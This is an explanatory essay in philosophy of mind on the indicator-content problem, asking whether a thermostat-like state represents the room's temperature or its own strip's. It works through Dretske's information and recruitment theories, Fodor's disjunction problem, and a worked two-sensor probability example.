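# The Indicator-Content Problem: Which Cause a Thermostat-like State Represents

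## The thermostat and the question of which cause it represents

The indicator-content problem comes from the part of philosophy of mind that tries to explain how a physical state can be about something. Philosophers call a state an *indicator* if it reliably goes with some condition. For example, mercury rises in warm air, and the needle of a fuel gauge drops as the tank empties. Some indicators also seem to be *representations*, which means that they stand for a condition and can be correct or incorrect about it. The *content* of a representation is whatever would have to be the case for it to be correct. The problem is what determines which cause an indicator's content concerns, since an indicator comes at the end of a series of causes and goes with all of them.

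A standard example is the household thermostat, which the philosopher Fred Dretske used in the 1980s. Dretske held that a state can represent a distant cause when several causal routes lead from that cause to the state. A reply associated with Robert Brandom is that the stimuli nearest to the state, taken together as one condition, are at least as good a candidate for what it represents. Either position is hard to understand without knowing why a device with only one route, such as a thermostat with a single strip, poses a problem.

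### From the room to the furnace

A traditional room thermostat contains a strip or coil of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. When the room cools, the air at the wall by the thermostat also cools, which cools the strip and makes it bend. When the strip bends far enough, it closes an electrical contact, current flows, and the furnace lights. A *causal chain* is a series of events like this one, leading from a condition in the world to an internal state. The room's temperature is a *distal cause* of the closed contact because it lies far back in the chain. The strip's temperature is a *proximal stimulus*, a cause close to the internal state.

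The links in the causal chain usually change together, though not exactly. The National Bureau of Standards' *Low-Voltage Room Thermostat Performance*, a 1983 engineering report on commercial thermostats, models the switch as responding to the temperature of the sensing strip, not the air. The strip's temperature lags behind the air's, changing at a rate equal to the difference between them divided by a time constant, typically around 15 minutes. If the air suddenly cooled by 6 degrees, the strip would cool by a little under 4 degrees in the next 15 minutes.

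The contact's closing correlates with the cold room, the cold air at the wall and the cold strip, and most closely with the strip. In the terms of probability theory, the strip's temperature *screens off* the room's. Let B mean that the contact closes, Q that the strip is below the set temperature and P that the room is below it. Then, at least roughly, Pr(B | Q & P) = Pr(B | Q) and Pr(B | not-Q & P) = Pr(B | not-Q). Once we know the strip's state, knowing the room's temperature doesn't help predict whether the contact is closed. Correlation therefore favors the strip over the room as the thing represented, or at best leaves them tied.

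The causal chain also extends beyond the room, to an open window or a cold front. A blog post, *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, quotes Dretske's 1981 version of the puzzle. A visitor presses a button, a bell rings, and the listener's eardrum vibrates. The listener's experience carries information about all of these events, so Dretske asks why the listener hears the bell rather than the button or the eardrum.

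Animals raise the same difficulty. Stephen Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a rat that has learned to press a bar when a light comes on. Some internal state of the rat indicates that the light is on, but in that laboratory it also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will now produce food.

### Ice on the strip

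Suppose the thermostat is set to 19 degrees and the room is at 22. Someone holds an ice cube against the strip, which bends, closing the contact and starting the furnace. We could describe the thermostat as wrong about the room or as right about the strip, which is cold. The same choice arises if someone holds a match to the strip in a freezing room and the furnace stays off. In each case, both descriptions fit the same physical events, so inspecting the metal more closely would not help us choose between them.

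Such cases also occur without an ice cube. UC Davis' *Cold Feedback Identifies Issues With Thermostat Placement* describes an office whose occupant found it chronically cold despite being able to adjust the thermostat. A site visit showed that the thermostat was directly behind a computer monitor.

Most of the thermostats that the National Bureau of Standards described contain an "anticipator", usually a small electric heater near the strip. While the furnace runs, the anticipator warms the strip by an effective 4 or 5 degrees, so the contact opens earlier than it would if only the air warmed the strip. The furnace then cycles more often and the room's temperature swings less. If the strip represents the room's temperature, manufacturers have designed it to misrepresent that temperature during ordinary heating, and the thermostat works better as a result. If the strip represents its own temperature,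 there is no error. On a third possible reading, the state of the switch represents whether the room needs more heat. The anticipator does not refute the view that thermostats represent rooms, but it makes their content harder to infer from good performance.

### Why indication is not enough

Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) draws the distinction that explains why the ice cube matters. If a patient's spots mean measles, then the patient has measles, because in this sense of "means", *x means that p* entails *p*. Grice called this *natural meaning*. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and it is not. Grice called this kind of meaning *nonnatural*.

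Later writers usually illustrate natural meaning with smoke and fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* says that if smoke in an unspoiled forest naturally means fire, then where there is smoke there was a fire. Smoke from some other source does not mean fire on that occasion, so it is not a false sign of fire.

Indication is the same thing as natural meaning. Stich states the dependency as a conditional: if the indicated condition had not obtained, the indicator would not have occurred. Misindication is therefore impossible. When the ice cube bends the strip, the bend indicates that the strip is cold, which is true, and not that the room is cold.

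Beliefs are different, since people often hold false ones. *Misrepresentation* is the occurrence of a state when its content is false, and an account of representation that leaves no room for it fails to distinguish representing something from merely being its effect. In *Disjunction and Distality*, William Roche and Elliott Sober say that a theory may allow that some types of belief are never false, but it is mistaken if it makes all false belief impossible.

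In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Jerry Fodor (1984) gave the best-known argument against using indication to explain error by treating a state's rare causes as mistakes. On that proposal, the thermostat's bend represents a cold room because a cold room usually causes it, and a bend caused by an ice cube is an error. Suppose that situations of type S normally cause states of type R, but that some occurrences of R, which Fodor called "wild", are caused by situations of type T. R then correlates better with the disjunction "S or T" than with S alone or T alone. If correlation fixes what a state represents, R represents "S or T", and an R caused by T is true. The bend would therefore represent "the room is cold or there is ice on the strip", and a bend caused by ice would not be an error.

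This is the *disjunction problem* of explaining why a state that either A or B can cause represents A rather than "A or B". Fodor used the name in his 1984 paper, but Roche and Sober find the core of the argument, without the name, in a 1983 article by Dretske.

Stich gives a case in which the disjunction is hard to dismiss as a trick. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and viceroy butterflies look like monarchs. The bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where both species are common. If viceroys gradually thin out from one end of a region to the other, Stich sees no principled way to say where the state stops indicating the disjunction. He therefore sees no principled way to say whether a bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy has made a mistake.

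### Three separate questions

It is easy to confuse the ice-cube puzzle with the disjunction problem, and to confuse either with a dispute about frogs and toads that takes up much of the same literature. They are worth separating because an answer to one may not help with the others.

The *distality problem* is to explain why a state represents a distal cause rather than a proximal stimulus in the same causal chain. In a thermostat, the cold room cools the metal strip, which makes the strip bend, so the bend could represent "the room is cold" or "the strip is cold". Roche and Sober trace this problem back at least to David Armstrong's work in 1968 and Dretske's in 1981. They call it diachronic because the candidates are earlier and later links in the chain. They call the disjunction problem synchronic because its candidates are related by logical entailment, as "that's a dog" entails "that's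 a dog or a distant fox". A theory could pick the right link but still assign a disjunctive content there, or it could rule out disjunctions but still imply that a visual state represents the stimulus at the retina.

Justin Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes a cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain, called T5(2) cells, that worms reliably activate. Philosophers disagree about whether this activity means that there is a worm, an edible snack, or a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis. All sides accept that the toad's state concerns the thing in front of the toad and not the toad's retina, so the dispute is only about which property the state represents that thing as having. Garson calls this the "vertical" problem and the distality problem the "horizontal" one.

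Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, had similarly distinguished a representation's topic from its comment on that topic. A thermometer's topic is the temperature, and its comment may be that the temperature is 95 degrees. Two people could agree that the thermostat's topic is the room and still disagree about whether its comment is that the room is cold, is below the setting or needs heat.

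The problems of distality and disjunction overlap in one kind of case, which much of the later argument concerns. In the thermostat, the nearer candidate is a single condition, the coldness of one strip, but perception is seldom so simple. As a tennis ball approaches, its image on the player's retina grows, yet the player still sees a ball of the same size. No single image can be the content of that perceptual state, because the state also occurs with images of other sizes. This seems a good reason to say that the state represents the ball.

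But we can combine these proximal stimuli into a single condition, a *disjunctive stimulus*, which holds when the retina is active in this region, or in that one, or in any other on the list. This condition accompanies the perceptual state at least as reliably as the ball does, so we now have to explain why the state represents the ball and not the disjunctive stimulus. Fodor's disjunction adds an unwanted cause, the ice, to the wanted one, the cold room. The disjunctive stimulus, however, leaves out the ball and consists of every pattern of stimulation through which the ball, or anything else, could produce the state.

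Roche and Sober systematically tested whether a more sophisticated use of correlation could determine what a state represents. They considered theories that fix content using only a set of candidate causes and the probabilities connecting them with the internal state. On one such theory, a state represents X exactly when the probability of X given the state is 1. On another, it represents the condition that makes the state most probable. They examined eight basic theories and 240 hybrids. The standard was generous, since a theory passed if it assigned the right content under at least one possible assignment of probabilities. Some theories passed the test for disjunction and others passed the test for distality, but none passed both. The result does not apply to theories that add something else to the probabilities, and it is a strong reason to look for such an addition.

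### Derived and original content

For an actual thermostat, the further ingredient is obviously its purpose. People make and install thermostats to keep rooms warm, so a furnace that starts because of an ice cube has started in error. Stich makes the same point about Dretske's example, observing that the designer determines the strip's function.

Content that a thing gets from its designers or users is *derived*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction, which mean what they do by convention. Thoughts do not seem to get their content this way. A person can think about percentages without any convention about what that thought means, and a toad's brain had no designer. Content that does not depend on anyone's intentions or conventions is *original* (or *underived*). Some philosophers doubt that any content is original,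 and would treat brains and vending machines alike in this respect. Causal theories of mental content are attempts to explain original content, on the assumption that it exists.

These theorists want to *naturalise* content. According to Fodor, this requires a theory of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C uses no words for meaning, truth, belief or intention. Grice's account of nonnatural meaning fails this test because it explains what a speaker means by what the speaker intends an audience to believe. "The strip represents the room because the installer wanted it to" fails for the same reason.

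Saying that a state represents whatever causes it under normal conditions would rule out ice cubes, but Fodor found that this works only where we already know what a thing is for. If a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, we take it to be wrong about the voltage, rather than right about "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know that a voltmeter is for measuring voltage. He then considered a coin in his pocket. Its diameter varies with his body temperature if the air temperature stays constant, and with the air temperature if his body temperature stays constant. There seems to be no reason to say that the diameter represents one of these temperatures and that the other is a background condition, since the coin's diameter is not for measuring anything. Even if "normal conditions" did exclude the ice, the distality problem would remain, because in a normal room the cold still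 reaches the contact through a cold strip.

Fodor thought there could be natural purposes, ones that nobody intended, and that a naturalistic theory could use them. Dretske was already using a related idea. His 1984 definition counts as a representational system anything whose *function* is to indicate how things stand with something else. But such a function helps only if it favours one link over the others, and Dretske saw that a simple detector provides little basis for this. Garson reports that Dretske, in 1986, judged organisms with a single means of detecting something, such as a bacterium steered by an internal magnet, to have "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". The same would be true of a thermostat with one strip and no designer.

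## Dretske's theory: carrying information and having the function to indicate

Dretske gave two accounts of which of the conditions correlated with a state is the one it represents. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he defined information and asked which part of the information a state carries is its content. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that content also depends on why the state came to control what an animal or device does. Both accounts apply to thermostats as well as animals, and they have trouble explaining why a thermostat would represent the room rather than its own bimetallic strip.

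### Information as certainty

Communication engineers measure how much information a signal carries. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, which generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. That number does not tell us what the signal is informative about. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave a definition that does. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

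Pr(s is F | r & k) = 1 and Pr(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a property, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if the probability that there is some fuel left, given the gauge's reading, is 1. Background knowledge can add to the information a signal carries. If a chess player already knows that only two squares were open to a knight, a message that the knight did not move to one of them also carries the information that it is on the other. A thermostat has no background knowledge, so we can ignore k.

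Dretske defended this demanding standard by describing two problems with a lower one. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the ball is red and large, since the probability of both together may be under 0.9. A lower standard would also let us have the information that something is true without knowing it. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we do not know that it is red, even though it probably is.

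The probability must reflect a lawful dependence. Two rooms may both happen to be at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, but a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would read 72 whatever the other room's temperature was.

Dretske held that we apply this standard against background conditions that we treat as fixed, which he called *channel conditions*. Otherwise, it may seem that nothing could meet the standard, since a voltmeter's spring can always weaken and a prankster can always interfere. We call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air, and we likewise call a voltmeter reliable while ignoring the remote possibility that its spring has weakened. Dretske conceded that the choice of which conditions to treat as fixed is partly pragmatic, even arbitrary.

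### Information about every link

Dretske accepted what he called the *xerox principle*: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. His definition supports the principle, because if Pr(B | C) = 1 and Pr(A | B) = 1, then B always accompanies C and A always accompanies B, so Pr(A | C) = 1. The principle fails at any lower standard. With a probability of 0.91 at each of two links, the probability across both could be only 0.83, so information could be lost over the whole chain even though each link preserves it.

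Suppose the thermostat's channel conditions exclude interference such as ice cubes and matches. The closed contact then carries the information that the strip is below the set temperature. The strip's being below that temperature carries the information that the air at the wall is too, and so on out to the room. By the xerox principle, the closed contact carries all of this information.

The contact correlated better with the strip than with the room because of cases in which the two differ, and the channel conditions now exclude those cases. If we include them, the probability that the room is cold, given a closed contact, falls below 1, and the contact no longer carries the information that the room is cold. Under the definition, the contact therefore carries information either about both the strip and the room or about the strip alone. In a device with one strip, no choice of channel conditions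 leaves the room as the only candidate.

### What a state primarily represents

A state carries more information than it represents, so Dretske needed a way to select which of that information it represents. Part of his answer was a distinction between analog and digital coding. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, imagined a speedometer that registers every speed from 0 to 99 miles per hour and feeds a converter with four tones. The third tone sounds whenever the speed is between 25 and 49. At 43 miles per hour, the speedometer carries the information that the speed is in that range, but only as part of something more specific. The tone carries nothing more specific about the speed, so in Dretske's terms it carries that information in *digital* form. The thermostat's contact is a similar converter with two outputs. It responds the same way to 12 degrees and 18, so it keeps only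 the information that the temperature is below 19.

This helps explain why a state might represent a broad condition rather than a detailed one, but it does not settle which link in the causal chain the state represents. The information a state carries in digital form is the most specific information it carries *about s*, so we have to choose s first. The contact carries the information "below 19" in digital form about both the room and the strip.

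Cummins (1989), in *Covariance III*, stated the 1981 theory without that restriction, so that a state's content is the piece of information *nested* in no other piece, as "it is a rectangle" is nested in "it is a square". In many causal chains this would favor the causes nearest the state. A ringing doorbell may guarantee that someone pressed the button, but pressing the button does not guarantee a ring if the wire is broken. The information about the button is then nested in the information about the bell, which is likewise nested in the information about the listener's eardrum.

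Dretske saw the difficulty and offered a test, which *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* describes. Suppose a listener's experience carries information about both the bell and the button. The experience gives *primary* representation to the bell, and only *secondary* representation to the button, if its information about the button depends on the link between button and bell while its information about the bell does not. If we short-circuit the wires so that the bell rings at random, the experience still carries information about the bell but none about the button, so the listener hears the bell. If the button were rusty and squeaked loudly, the listener could hear it even with the wires cut.

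The test works well for ranking the room ahead of more distant causes, such as the weather. If a cold front has cooled the room, we can break that link by sealing and air-conditioning the room. The contact will still carry information about the room but not about the weather, so the room has primary representation relative to the front. But the test also ranks the strip ahead of the room. If we seal the strip in a box with its own cooler, the contact carries information about the strip but not about the room, so the strip has primary representation and the room has only secondary. Dretske recognized that the same reasoning threatened to make the eardrum the thing heard.

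For perception, Dretske appealed to *constancy*, the stability of a thing's apparent size, shape and color. An approaching tennis ball, for example, keeps looking the same size. He argued that visual experience is therefore sensitive to "the behavior of more distant elements in the causal chain", not to that of the receptors. On his definition, an experience carries the information that a particular retinal image occurred only if, given the experience, the probability of that image is 1. Many different images can produce the same experience, so it can carry information about the ball without carrying information about which image the ball produced. But as Dan Ryder pointed out in a comment on the blog post, the experience might still represent the disjunctive stimulus, that is, the occurrence of one or another of those images.

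Dretske's other answer concerned belief. A person's belief that Elmer has died carries no information about whether that person read the news, heard it or saw Elmer die. A voltmeter's pointer, by contrast, can register a voltage only by way of a current, a magnetic field and a torque on the armature, so it also carries information about these intermediate events. According to Dretske, this is why voltmeters do not believe anything. The same reasoning applies to a thermostat with one strip. The 1981 theory therefore does not support placing the thermostat's content in the room, and it gives a reason to deny that the thermostat has the kind of content that beliefs have.

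### Learning and error

A state cannot carry false information, because carrying information requires a probability of 1. To explain false belief, Dretske turned to learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If seeing an airplane later activates the same structure, the child has misrepresented the airplane as a bird, because learning developed that structure to carry information about birds.

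Cummins thought Dretske's appeal to a learning period could not work. It leaves out innate representations. Learners also seem to acquire concepts without ever applying them perfectly, so it is hard to say when the learning period ends, except by stipulating that it ends once the state is a perfect indicator. And if an airplane can trigger the state after the learning period, one flying past during that period would presumably have triggered it too, so the state never guaranteed that a bird was present.

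One of Dretske's own examples makes it harder to say that the thermostat represents the room's temperature. A child learns the concept of water from samples that all contain oxygen atoms. Dretske asked why the child has not acquired a concept of things containing oxygen instead, and answered that we can separate the two conditions. Rust and air contain oxygen, but the child does not call them water. We can separate the room's temperature from the strip's in the same way, by holding ice against the strip in a warm room. The contact closes, so it is responding to the strip, just as the child responds to water.

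### Recruitment

Dretske's 1988 theory considers a state's history as well as the information it carries. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the theory by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. In their example, a friend's garage door opens as the day warms up. The *triggering* cause is the rise in temperature, which bends the strip in a thermostat and starts the motor. The *structuring* cause is the reason the strip's bending leads to this movement and not some other. The friend may have connected the thermostat to the door after finding that opening it cools the house, or may have done it as a joke.

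In Dretske's theory, what a state indicates can be part of a structuring cause. Suppose a rat in a training box has an internal state, C, that indicates that a light is on. At first C has no effect on the rat's paw. Then the rat happens to press a bar while the light is on and receives food, which it would not have received in the dark. After enough repetitions, C causes the paw movement, M. The rat's other states did not come to cause M, because they did not indicate the light. So C's indicating the light helps explain why C now causes M. Dretske calls this process *recruitment* and holds that it gives C the function of indicating the light. From then on C represents the light, and if something else triggers C in the dark, C misrepresents.

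Lockery and Stich compared this scheme with classical conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon and connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. When experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with shocks to the tail, that neuron's connection grew stronger and an unpaired neuron's did not. The training strengthened an existing connection, whereas an electrician installing a thermostat adds a wire. Lockery and Stich did not think this difference mattered, because what the neuron indicates still explains why it, rather than its neighbor, gained influence over the gill. The result is good evidence that nervous systems recruit indicators, but it concerns a choice between neurons, not between the successive causes of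 one neuron's activity.

### Where functions come from

An engineer gives the indicator in a thermostat its function. *The Nature of Consciousness* summarizes Dretske's division of representational systems by the source of their functions. The symbols on a map indicate nothing by themselves, and people give them their function. Gauges do indicate something by themselves, because their states depend causally on it, but people still decide what they are for. Natural systems, such as the sensory systems of animals, have indicator functions that nobody assigned.

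A thermostat's strip bends in the cold regardless of anyone's purposes, but an engineer gave it the function of indicating the room's temperature, so its content is derived, like a gauge's. As Lockery and Stich observe, the example can only illustrate the theory, because it leaves the engineer's beliefs and goals unexplained. The test of the theory is whether learning or evolution can also give a state the function of indicating something.

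### Does the strip's shape do the work?

The philosopher Gerard O'Brien objected that Dretske had misdescribed even the engineer's choice. Manufacturers use a bimetallic strip because its curvature varies in an orderly way with the air's temperature, so that they can set it to complete a circuit at a chosen point, and not merely because the temperature affects it. O'Brien supports this with two imagined cases. If the curvature matched the temperature without being caused by it, the furnace would still come on at the right times. If warm air heated the strip without changing its shape, the causal link would remain but the thermostat would not work. O'Brien concludes that the thermostat's success depends on a kind of resemblance, in which the relations among the strip's curvatures mirror those among the temperatures.

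The best reply starts from the distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Rupert (2018), who defends Dretske against other critics, points out in *Representation and mental representation* that Dretske never claimed content triggers movement. The physical properties of a state always do that. So Dretske can agree that the strip closes the contact because of its shape, and still hold that what the shape indicates explains why someone put the strip there.

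O'Brien's imagined cases separate shape from indication less cleanly than they seem to. The internal state that interests Dretske is the strip's being bent to a certain degree. If the strip kept its shape at every temperature, its shape would indicate nothing, so this case removes the indication along with the curvature. In the other case, whether the curvature indicates the temperature depends on why the two match. If some law ensures the match, perhaps because a third thing causes both, the curvature does indicate the temperature, since Dretske required lawful dependence and not a direct causal link. If the match is an accident, the furnace has worked by luck, and a manufacturer would have no reason to expect it to keep working.

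O'Brien is right that an indicator must also have a physical form that the rest of the device can use, and Dretske says too little about this. But resemblance would not determine which link the strip represents, because the curvature mirrors the strip's own temperature at least as well as the room's. O'Brien accepts that a set of curvatures can mirror many things, and says that the device's dispositions to behave toward the air tie the set to the air's temperature. In that case, what the thermostat does determines which link the strip represents, and resemblance determines only which temperature each curvature stands for.

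### Does recruitment pick out one condition?

Lockery and Stich raised a different doubt, about whether recruitment can select one condition from the many that a state indicates. They too use the example of a bird that avoids both monarch butterflies and the harmless viceroys that look like them, and they add that a few monarchs have not stored the poison that makes the others taste foul. The bird's internal state might represent all monarchs, anything that is either a monarch or a viceroy, or only noxious monarchs. According to Dretske, the state represents the condition whose indication explains why it causes avoidance. Since only noxious monarchs ever tasted foul to the bird, the state seems to represent noxious monarchs.

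Lockery and Stich use the rat to argue that this is too narrow. Suppose pressing the bar while the light is on brings food only some of the time. By the same reasoning, C would represent only the flashes during which pressing brought food. Yet the rat still presses during the other flashes, and its visual system cannot distinguish them from the rewarded ones. It seems more natural to say that C represents the light, whether or not pressing brings food. But if the reason is that the triggering mechanism cannot distinguish the flashes, the same reason applies to the bird, which cannot distinguish a monarch from a viceroy. The bird's state would then represent anything that triggers it, and could never be false.

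Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, reports Dretske's response to Stich's related puzzle about the region where the mix of monarchs and viceroys gradually changes. Dretske replied that indication requires perfect reliability, so the bird has a monarch indicator only where there is no chance of meeting a viceroy. Richardson objects that the wind might always carry a viceroy in, so Dretske must mean that the chance is small enough to ignore, and Dretske had no principled way to say how small that is. Channel conditions raise the same difficulty, and here the answer determines what the bird's state indicates.

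Rupert's reading of the theory avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose that cows cause a certain state in a farmhand, and that horses occasionally cause it too. The state then indicates "cow or horse", because only the disjunction has a probability of 1 given the state. When a cow is there and the state sends the farmhand for a milking stool, the action succeeds and the connection grows stronger. When the animal is a horse, the action fails and the connection does not grow stronger. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating cows, although it has never been a perfect indicator of them. This is a better account of how error is possible, but it changes the explanation. The state gained control of the action because cows were present when the action succeeded, not because it indicated cows, which strictly it did not.

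### Which link explains the recruitment?

On Rupert's reading, reinforcement can select for indicating one condition rather than another only if the two sometimes occur separately. Cows and horses do, but a cold room and a cold strip ordinarily do not. When lighting the furnace was useful, both the room and the strip were cold, and the room's temperature affected the contact through the strip. Anyone who recruits the strip to indicate the room's temperature also recruits it to indicate its own, because it indicates the room's temperature by indicating its own. According to Cummins, Dretske assumed in 1986 that a state can have the function of indicating a condition only if it would do so under optimal conditions. That assumption doesn't help choose between the two temperatures, because the strip's bend indicates both under optimal conditions.

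There is still some reason to think the strip represents the room's temperature rather than its own. An engineer would reject a strip sealed in a box, even though it would indicate its own temperature perfectly, and would accept a quite different sensor that indicated the room's temperature. So the engineer cares about the room's temperature, and the strip's temperature is only a means of detecting it. This seems right, but it relies on what the engineer wants, and a theory of original content cannot use that.

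For the rat, food would have to take the engineer's place. If an electrode had stimulated the rat's retina in the dark, pressing the bar would have brought no food. The food therefore depended on the light and not on the retina, which counts in favor of the light as what C represents. But if the light had been on while the rat wore a blindfold, C would not have occurred and could not have gained control of the paw. C's connection with the light explains why pressing brought food when C occurred, and its connection with the retina explains why C occurred at all. Dretske's claim that C causes M *because* of what C indicates does not require us to count only one of these connections.

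Adding a rule that C represents only the condition on which the food depends may place the content too far back in the causal chain. If a single switch controls both the light and the food dispenser, the food depends on the switch, and pressing the bar would bring food even if the bulb had burned out. The rule would then make C represent the switch, which is no more plausible than saying that we hear the doorbell button rather than the bell.

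If the proximal stimulus varied between occasions while the distal condition stayed the same, recruitment would provide a stronger basis for saying which of the two the internal state represents. Dretske's 1986 argument concerns such systems, in which several causal chains share one distal cause.

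## Dretske's answer: several causal chains that meet in one distal cause

In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske asked how a physical system could get something wrong when it had no designer or user whose purposes it could fail to serve. He answered that error becomes possible once an animal has more than one way of detecting the same thing. Its internal state can then correlate more closely with that thing than with any one of the stimuli the thing produces.

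### Functional meaning and the single channel

Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, explains the essay's starting point with Dretske's example of a fuel gauge. If the needle rests on "full" while the tank is empty, its position does not naturally mean that the tank is full, because natural meaning cannot be false. But the needle's function is to indicate how much fuel there is, and it normally rests on "full" only when the tank is full. Dretske said that the position therefore has the *functional meaning* that the tank is full, even when the tank is empty. A state misrepresents when its functional meaning is false.

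On this account, a state can have the function of indicating something only if it normally indicates that thing. This helps with fuel gauges, where people choose the function, but it does not solve the distality problem for animals, because an animal's state normally indicates its nearest cause as well as more distant ones. If its function were to indicate the nearest cause, the state would occur only when that cause did, so it could never be false.

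For Dretske, an animal's needs don't settle what its internal states represent. The philosopher Berent Enç had suggested that a fruit fly's light receptor has the function of helping the fly reach humid places, since dark places tend to be humid. Dretske did not object to this description, but he argued that the receptor can do this by indicating how bright the light is, so no part of the fly needs to have the function of indicating humidity. We could say the same of a thermostat with one strip, which keeps the room warm by indicating the strip's own temperature.

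Slater thought Dretske could have resisted this conclusion. Some bacteria steer by internal magnets, and she argued that there is no reason to think these magnets would have evolved if their direction had not correlated with the direction of safe water. An explanation of why the mechanism exists must therefore mention the water. This seems right, but the explanation must also mention the magnetic field, without which the magnets could not have steered the bacteria.

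Correlation doesn't pick out the distal cause either when there is only one *channel*, or route by which a condition can bring about the internal state. Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, explains why, in general, correlation favors the nearest link, as it did in the thermostat. Each link can have a cause other than the usual one, so the later a link comes in the chain, the more reliably it correlates with the response.

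### Adding a second channel

Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Let F be the presence of a snake, S1 the pattern of light the snake casts on the rat's retina, and S2 the vibration the snake's rattle produces in the rat's ear. Either S1 or S2 is enough to cause an internal state R, which makes the rat jump away.

R can follow S1 alone when the snake is silent, or S2 alone when the snake is hidden. Because either stimulus can be absent when R occurs, R indicates neither S1 nor S2. But in the rat's normal surroundings both kinds of stimulus come from a snake, so R does indicate F. In Dretske's words, R can indicate that F is present "without indicating anything about the intermediate conditions".

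Dretske then supposed that the detection system as a whole has the function of enabling the animal to detect F. With one channel, this left the content of the internal state open, since the state could serve that function by indicating the stimulus. The rat's state R cannot serve it by indicating S1 or S2, because R indicates neither. R does indicate the snake, so its function is to indicate the snake.

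This allows for error. A coiled rope might cast the same pattern on the retina as a snake, producing S1 and then R. There is no snake, so R does not naturally mean that there is one, but R still has the function of indicating snakes and is therefore false. When ice cooled the thermostat's strip, we could describe the closed contact as correct about the strip instead of wrong about the room. We cannot likewise describe R as correct about S1, because R did not indicate S1 even when a snake was there.

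Dretske allowed that the channels might all belong to a single sense that uses different signs of F, as a rat might recognize a snake by its coils or by its head. He required a mechanism that "transforms a variety of different sensory inputs" into one state that determines what the animal does. Garson points out that one such mechanism is the process that keeps an approaching tennis ball looking the same size.

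### A thermostat with two sensors

We can adapt the argument to a thermostat by giving it two sensors, on opposite walls, and a relay that starts the furnace when either sensor trips. Let R be the closing of the relay. Suppose the room is cold half the time. In a cold room, each sensor trips with probability 0.8, independently of the other. When a sensor fails to trip, it is perhaps because a lamp is warming it. In a warm room, neither sensor trips.

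Both sensors miss a cold room with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the relay closes in a cold room with probability 0.96. Since the room is cold half the time, the overall probability of R is 0.48. Sensor 1 trips with an overall probability of 0.4, and whenever it trips the relay closes. Hence

Pr(room is cold | R) = 0.48 / 0.48 = 1

Pr(sensor 1 has tripped | R) = 0.4 / 0.48 ≈ 0.83.

By Dretske's 1981 definition, R carries the information that the room is cold, but not that sensor 1 has tripped or, by symmetry, that sensor 2 has. No choice of background conditions could produce this result in a thermostat with one strip. Unlike the single strip, sensor 1 also doesn't screen off the room from R. If sensor 1 has not tripped, the relay still closes with probability 0.8 in a cold room and never in a warm one, so the room's temperature helps us predict R even when we know the state of sensor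 1.

As described so far, the device never makes a mistake, because the relay never closes in a warm room. Now let each sensor trip falsely in a warm room with probability 0.01. The probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which raises the overall probability of R to about 0.49. The figures become

Pr(room is cold | R) = 0.48 / 0.48995 ≈ 0.98

Pr(sensor 1 has tripped | R) = 0.405 / 0.48995 ≈ 0.83.

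About one closing in fifty now occurs in a warm room. If R represents the room as cold, these closings are errors. The room is still a much better candidate than either sensor for what R represents, though Brandom's rule about single chains might suggest otherwise.

Given R, a cold room is more probable than a trip of sensor 1 only if the sensors sometimes miss a cold room. If each sensor trips with probability *a* in a cold room and *b* in a warm one, *b* must be less than *a*(1 − *a*). When *a* is 0.8, for example, *b* must be below 0.16. But if the sensors never miss a cold room, so that *a* is 1, then *a*(1 − *a*) is 0 and the cold room can at best be equally probable. If *b* is then 0.01, the probability given R is about 0.98 for the cold room and 0.99 for sensor 1. Oddly, a manufacturer who perfected the sensors' response to cold would thereby remove Dretske's reason for saying that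 the relay represents the room and not a sensor. This matters less for animals, which often hear a thing without seeing it or see it without hearing it.

The calculation compares the room with each sensor separately. But whenever R occurs, *at least one* of the sensors has tripped, and this condition is nearer to R than the room is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise mentions "some complex function" of all the intermediate causes as a rival content. Garson reports that Dretske noticed this rival, the disjunctive stimulus, and hoped to exclude it by appealing to animals that learn new signs of F.

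### How reliable must an indicator be?

If the relay sometimes closes in a warm room by mistake, the probability of a cold room given R is below 1, so by Dretske's 1981 definition R no longer carries the information that the room is cold. We could restore the probability of 1 by counting the absence of false trips among the channel conditions, the background conditions that Dretske treated as fixed. R would then carry information about the room and not about either sensor, and it would be false whenever those conditions failed. But Dretske had already conceded that the choice of such conditions is partly pragmatic.

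By 1986 Dretske had also relaxed the requirement. According to Slater, he held that a ringing doorbell naturally means that someone is at the door because squirrels and woodpeckers do not in fact ring doorbells, although no law of nature prevents them. If they started ringing them, the ring would no longer mean that someone is at the door, but until then a local regularity is enough.

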